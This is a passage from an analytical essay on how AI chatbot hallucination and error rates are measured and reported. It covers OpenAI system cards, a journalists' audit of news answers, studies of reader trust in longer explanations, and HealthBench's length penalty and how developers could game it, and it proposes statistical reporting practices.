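The text doesn't specify whether the 60% drop is in the share of claims that are false or the share of responses that are flawed, and the two drops can differ a lot. If half of the earlier model's responses were flawed, cutting the share of false claims by 60% while keeping the number of claims the same would reduce flawed responses from 50% to 24%, a drop of 52%. If 80% were flawed, the drop would be 41%. Shorter answers would bring the drop in flawed responses closer to 60%, and Sol's answers on HealthBench were 21% shorter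 than GPT-5.5 Instant's.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same two measures as the July card. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors, with the largest improvements at the fastest settings. OpenAI shows the sizes of these improvements only in a chart.

OpenAI's October update to GPT-6 Luna did worse on six measures, which could be two rates on each of three prompt sets, as in the August report. If so, the share of flawed responses rose even though Luna's answers to health questions had become shorter.

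### Prompts that users flagged

Prompts that earlier models failed on are useful for finding weaknesses, but they can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions wrong each time it answers, and users flag the 100 it happened to get wrong. When the same model answers those 100 again, it gets about 10 wrong, so its error rate on them appears to fall from 100% to 10% although the model has not changed.

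OpenAI's reports compare two models on the flagged prompts, which removes much of this effect if both write new answers. Some of it may remain, because the set contains mistakes that the older models make repeatedly but few that only the newer model makes. The newer model's advantage is largest if the flagged conversations came from the baseline model. OpenAI says only that they came from its prior models, so the size of the effect is unknown.

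The rates on these sets also don't measure a user's risk of getting an error. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that the absolute rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 figures on ChatGPT traffic are the better guide to the errors users encountered, but they count only major errors per response.

### Anthropic and Google

Other developers report factual errors differently from OpenAI. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests for what Anthropic calls factual hallucinations and input hallucinations. The card also covers related behaviour, such as whether the model accepts a false premise or gives way under pressure. According to the guide, Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. That comparison includes only Claude models, so it doesn't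 show whether Mythos Preview's answers contain fewer false claims than ChatGPT's.

Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% at launch on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of short factual questions. A short-answer score measures how many facts a model can supply, but not how often its long answers contain errors. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's error rates on ChatGPT traffic, because those answers contain several claims each and the models could browse the web.

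### An audit by journalists

Outside auditors usually judge whole responses. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published an audit of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

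At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. This figure is broader than a hallucination rate, because an accurate answer could fail for attributing its information to the wrong source. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%, which is the closest equivalent to OpenAI's response rate.

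That is almost the same as the 20.6% of GPT-4o responses in which OpenAI found a major error. GPT-4o is the relevant comparison because the journalists collected their answers before GPT-5 came out. The agreement is partly luck, since the audit combined four assistants, asked only about news, and relied on journalists who knew the stories, while OpenAI used a language model to grade a broad mix of prompts. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's rate for major errors was not far too low for models of that period.

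The audit's 20% is closer than it looks to GPT-5.2's result on current events, where fewer than 1% of claims were false. If 0.9% of claims were false and errors were independent, a news summary with 25 claims would have a 20% chance of containing at least one error. Some of the difference may still be real progress, because GPT-5.2 is a newer model and OpenAI tested it with browsing.

Differences between assistants in the audit also depend on what the journalists counted. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. A measure that checked only whether its claims were true would have missed many of these problems.

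## What readers experience, and how to report errors to match it

An error rate describes a set of answers, but the effect on a reader also depends on whether they notice the errors and whether the answer contains what they needed.

### Longer answers raise confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation if its answer is right. They showed each of 301 online participants 40 questions with a model's answer and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. They chose many questions that were hard for the models, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

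One experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the length of the explanation. The long version was what the model wrote when it wasn't asked to be brief, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. The short version had 24 to 34 words. The third version had no explanation, only a statement of about 9 words such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the explanations didn't help them spot mistakes. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would rate the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare statements, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

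This suggests that padding could harm readers while improving the score. The extra text lowers the share of false claims and may also make readers more confident in the errors that remain. Readers would trust a terse answer less, even if it deserved more trust. However, the study lengthened the explanation of a single answer and didn't add unrelated truths. Readers might find a biography of Curie less convincing if it included trivial facts, such as that she was born.

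A smaller study had a similar result. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without the model's explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an increase that could easily be chance with 700 questions.

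Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted answers less when the model wrote that it was not sure. When this wording matched the model's internal probability, they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though their own answers were no more accurate. A false claim that the model marks as doubtful may therefore do less harm than a confident one. The three measures count both the same unless the evaluator labels them separately.

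### What readers check and what they miss

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they resemble people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar topic. But this was a paid task, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

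People who check claims can still be confident and wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared ways of helping people judge claims, including retrieved passages and explanations written by a model. With help, participants' average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for judgments they got wrong. Taking longer made almost no difference to accuracy.

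None of these experiments measured how often people check a chatbot's answers in everyday use, and Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look anything up for the trivia questions. The rate matters because padding can hide errors from a reader who checks only a few claims. If a reader checks five random claims from one of the answers about Curie, they have a 78% chance of finding at least one of the two errors in the ordinary answer, but only a 45% chance in the padded one. A reader who skips the obvious statements would do equally well with both, so the harm depends on how people choose what to check.

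Checking claims doesn't reveal omissions. A reader could confirm both claims in the terse answer and still not know what it left out.

The evidence on omissions is weaker. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested a medical system built by their employer, TietAI, on HealthBench Professional, a version of OpenAI's health test with 525 cases from clinicians' conversations. Answers under 2,000 characters did worst, averaging 47 out of 100, compared with 68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The researchers attribute the low scores to missing clinical details. That is plausible, but the short answers may have been to different kinds of question, and a low test score doesn't show that a patient would be harmed. To measure harm, researchers would have to give people complete and incomplete answers and compare what they did next.

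### What to publish beside an error rate

A developer can improve either error rate without helping readers, but it is harder to improve all of the following figures that way.

| Figure | If answers add obvious truths | If answers stop early |
|---|---|---|
| False-claim share | Falls | Usually falls |
| Per-response error rate | Stays the same or rises | Falls |
| Claims per response | Rises | Falls |
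| Share of listed facts covered | Stays the same | Falls |

A developer who padded answers would have to report longer answers with no gain in coverage, and one who made them terse would have to report lower coverage. The coverage score should use a list of facts, preferably with the important ones marked, because recall at K also counts obvious truths.

An average of 20 claims per response can describe answers that all make 20 claims or a mix of very short and very long ones, so the average alone is not enough. A histogram would show which, or the developer could give the median and the claim counts that 10% and 90% of responses fall below. It also helps to publish how many responses had no false claims, one, two and so on, as Das and colleagues did for legal questions. Responses that make no claims should be listed separately.

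Readers also need to know which splitter and checker were used, what counted as a false claim, and the test's settings. Even OpenAI, which wrote HealthBench, misconfigured its earlier evaluations of GPT-6 Astra on that test, and it revised the figures on 22 September 2026.

### Comparing systems at the same length

The simplest way to show the effect of length is to group responses by number of claims and plot both error rates for each group. If the false-claim share stays flat as answers get longer, longer answers contain more errors only because they contain more claims. If it rises, the claims in longer answers are less reliable.

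This plot's weakness is that long answers may go to harder questions. The length groups in the MDIA study have the same problem, so they can't show whether a short answer would have scored better if it had been longer. Asking every system the same questions at several requested lengths, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4o, avoids most of this problem.

An overall error rate can favour the worse of two systems if their answers differ in length. In this invented example, the percentages in the last three columns are per-response error rates.

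| System | Share of answers that are short | Short answers | Long answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 30% | 26% |
| B | 80% | 12% | 36% | 17% |

System A has a lower error rate than System B on both short and long answers, but B's overall rate is about a third lower because it mostly writes short answers. If the evaluator gives the two lengths equal weight, A's rate is 20% and B's is 24%.

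Matching answers by length gives a model no credit for choosing the right length. If most users want short answers, B's brevity is an advantage, and the overall rate better reflects what they will get. Matching also doesn't detect padding, because it groups an answer with ten informative claims with one that has five informative claims and five obvious ones.

### OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench

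A developer can also correct a score for length with a formula, as OpenAI does for HealthBench. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria worth positive or negative points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, rather than an error rate. Longer answers have more chances to meet the positive criteria, so they tend to score higher.

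To estimate this effect, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line. The GPT-5.5 system card gives the resulting correction, which amounts to:

adjusted score = score − rate × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

Scores run from 0 to 100. An answer with 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. The rate of this adjustment is 2.99 points for the main HealthBench set, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, 3.92 for a set of hard questions and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus.

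GPT-5.1's answers to the Professional questions averaged 4,863 characters, which is 2,863 over the limit. This lowers its score by 8.4 points, from 48.0 to 39.6. Even before the length adjustment, its score on that set was the lowest of the five models in the card. On the main set, the adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from the highest score of the five to the lowest. The next table shows the main set, along with GPT-5.6 Sol from the July card. The last column shows the scores recalculated at half of OpenAI's rate.

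| Model | Average characters | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Adjusted at half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 56.3 |

Sol has the lowest unadjusted score in the table and the second-highest adjusted score. It passes GPT-5.5 only if the rate is above about 2.6 points. The gap between them is small, though. OpenAI says the main set is approaching a noise ceiling for its best models and recommends the Professional set instead. On that set, Sol leads GPT-5.5 both before adjustment (64.1 against 57.2) and after it (60.5 against 51.8).

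#### Who sets the penalty

OpenAI designed the test, estimated the penalty from its own models and then used it to rank them. If another company's models gain more or less from each extra 500 characters, the penalty would correct their scores by the wrong amount. The adjustment also makes OpenAI's recent record look better. On the main set, the unadjusted score fell by 8.5 points between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, while the adjusted score rose by 3.1.

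The adjustment is still defensible, because without it a developer could raise the score by making answers longer. OpenAI also publishes the unadjusted scores and average lengths, so anyone can redo the calculation with a different rate. But the rate now affects work outside OpenAI. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares medical AI systems, follows OpenAI's procedure and reports the length-adjusted Professional score. It would be better if an independent group set the rate, based on the answer length clinicians find useful.

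#### How a developer could game it

Cruz and Rey-Blanco showed how a developer can tune a system to the penalty. They told their system to write 2,000 to 3,000 characters and added a final step to trim anything longer. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the adjusted score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

The shorter answers reduced the length penalty by up to 4.7 points, but the score rose by only 1.1, so the unadjusted score probably fell by 3 or 4 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the reported score fell from 67.7 to 65.9. Cruz and Rey-Blanco consider the cap a net gain under OpenAI's grader, and the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. But they warn that the penalty may discourage useful content such as references, caveats and warnings specific to a patient. They suggest leaving references out of the character count and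 asking clinicians to check how quality varies with length.

The bonus for short answers is easier to exploit. If the formula applies down to zero characters, an empty answer earns 12 points on the main set and almost 16 on the hard set, where GPT-5.5 scores 31.5. More realistically, a system gains on the main set by deleting any 500 characters that contribute less than 2.99 points. OpenAI says it doesn't give its models details of the penalty in their prompts, but a developer could still train a model to write less. Removing the bonus for answers under 2,000 characters would fix this. Sol's score on the main set would then be at most 55.6, just below GPT-5.5's.

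A straight-line length penalty would suit the per-response error rate less well, because that rate levels off as answers get longer. Plotting the rate against length shows the same information without a penalty.

### Requiring several figures at once

A buyer or regulator can set limits on several figures and require a system to meet all of them. The answers about Curie show why one limit is not enough. Suppose a complete answer covers 30 listed facts, and the full answer covers 27 of them, the ordinary and padded answers 8 each, and the terse answer 2. A limit of 10% on the false-claim share rules out only the ordinary answer. Also requiring at least half of the listed facts leaves only the full answer. If the buyer also allows no false claims, no answer passes, and the buyer has to decide which limit to relax.

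Averages across responses can still hide how many responses are good. Suppose half of a system's responses contain a major error and half leave out a vital fact. If the same responses have both faults, the other half are good, but if no response has both, none are good. The two averages are the same in either case, so the developer should also publish the share of responses that meet every requirement.

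PhysicianBench, one of the tests that *InclusionMed* uses, gives an AI agent 100 tasks in electronic health records and counts a task as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint. There are 670 checkpoints in total, or about seven per task. An agent that passed each one 95% of the time, independently, would complete about 71% of the tasks.

An all-or-nothing rule works best with a short list of requirements that matter. If the list includes every minor detail, almost every response will fail, and the pass rate will have the same weakness that the per-response error rate has for long answers.

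### How certain the figures are

Claims in the same response tend to be right or wrong together, so checking 5,000 claims gives less information than the number suggests. When responses have the same length, the reduction depends on the intra-response correlation:

equivalent independent claims = total claims ÷ (1 + (claims per response − 1) × correlation)

With 500 responses of 10 claims each and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same response, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 5,000 claims estimate the false-claim share about as precisely as 1,790 independent ones would. If the measured share is 5%, the 95% interval is about 4% to 6%. An auditor who treated the claims as independent would get 4.4% to 5.6%, and might mistake a chance difference between two systems for a real one.

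The correlations estimated earlier for legal questions ranged from about 0.07 to 0.3. The 5,000 claims would be equivalent to about 3,070 independent claims at the lowest correlation and 1,350 at the highest. Uneven response lengths reduce the information further. If half of the responses had 2 claims and half had 18, the 5,000 claims would be equivalent to only about 1,230 independent claims at a correlation of 0.2.

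With the same correlation, an auditor learns more from additional responses than from longer ones:

| Responses | Claims per response | Claims to check | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,790 |
| 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 2,310 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 2,780 |

At this correlation, 500 responses can't give more information than 2,500 independent claims, however long the answers are. When the answers are long, the auditor could save money by checking a random sample of claims from each one, though this would miss some of the flawed responses.

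#### Resampling whole responses

An auditor doesn't need to know the correlation to calculate an interval. The usual method is to draw 500 responses at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keep all the claims in each response drawn. The auditor calculates the false-claim share and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Resampling individual claims would ignore which claims came from the same response and make the interval too narrow.

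The same draws give intervals for the per-response error rate and the coverage score. To compare two systems on the same questions, the auditor should draw questions and keep both systems' answers to each, so that both are scored on the same mix of easy and hard questions. If a system answered each question several times, the auditor should keep those answers together too.

Small tests can be misleading. Cruz and Rey-Blanco tried a change to their system on 50 HealthBench Professional cases, and the score rose by 3.4 points. On all 525 cases, the same change lowered the score by 2.5 points. They estimate a standard error of about 7 points for 50 cases and 2.3 points for 525.

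Resampling doesn't account for mistakes by the checker. Two checkers scored the same answers from the final version of one system at 62.7 and 65.9, a gap larger than the standard error. A second checker can reveal this problem, but only a sample of claims labelled by people can show which checker is more accurate.

#### Testing a limit

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of responses are flawed, an auditor needs to check 299 responses and find none flawed, or 473 and find only one flawed.

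When a system must meet several limits, the auditor can test each one at the usual 5% risk of wrongly passing a system. A system that violates one of the limits can pass overall only by passing that limit's test by luck, so the overall risk stays at or below 5%. But good systems become more likely to fail with each added test. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 66% chance of passing all four.

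### Matching the figure to the use

A reader who asks about a dose depends on a few claims and may act on them immediately. The share of claims that are false is of little use here, because it counts a wrong dose the same as any minor error.

A better figure is the share of answers in which the dose and every necessary warning are present and correct. Warnings matter because an answer can be dangerous without containing a false claim. Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe a request to translate instructions to take loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. A faithful translation would have no errors, but loperamide is unsafe for diarrhoea with a fever, so the patient needs a warning. A terse answer could also leave out a necessary warning. Refusals need a separate count, since sending someone to a pharmacist is inconvenient but much safer than giving a wrong dose.

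A researcher surveying a topic wants many facts and can check the ones they plan to use. The per-response error rate doesn't help them choose a system, because almost every long survey contains an error. The share of claims that are false is more useful. If that share is 5%, ten claims picked at random have a 40% chance of including at least one false one, which is a good reason to check all ten.

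The share should exclude obvious truths added as padding, because the researcher won't use them. A coverage score that gives more weight to important facts shows whether the survey missed a major result, which the researcher is unlikely to discover by checking the claims it makes.

Someone copying a line onto a museum label needs the per-response error rate for very short answers, which is at the left end of the plot of error against length. A system that writes excellent long biographies won't necessarily have the lowest error rate on answers that short.
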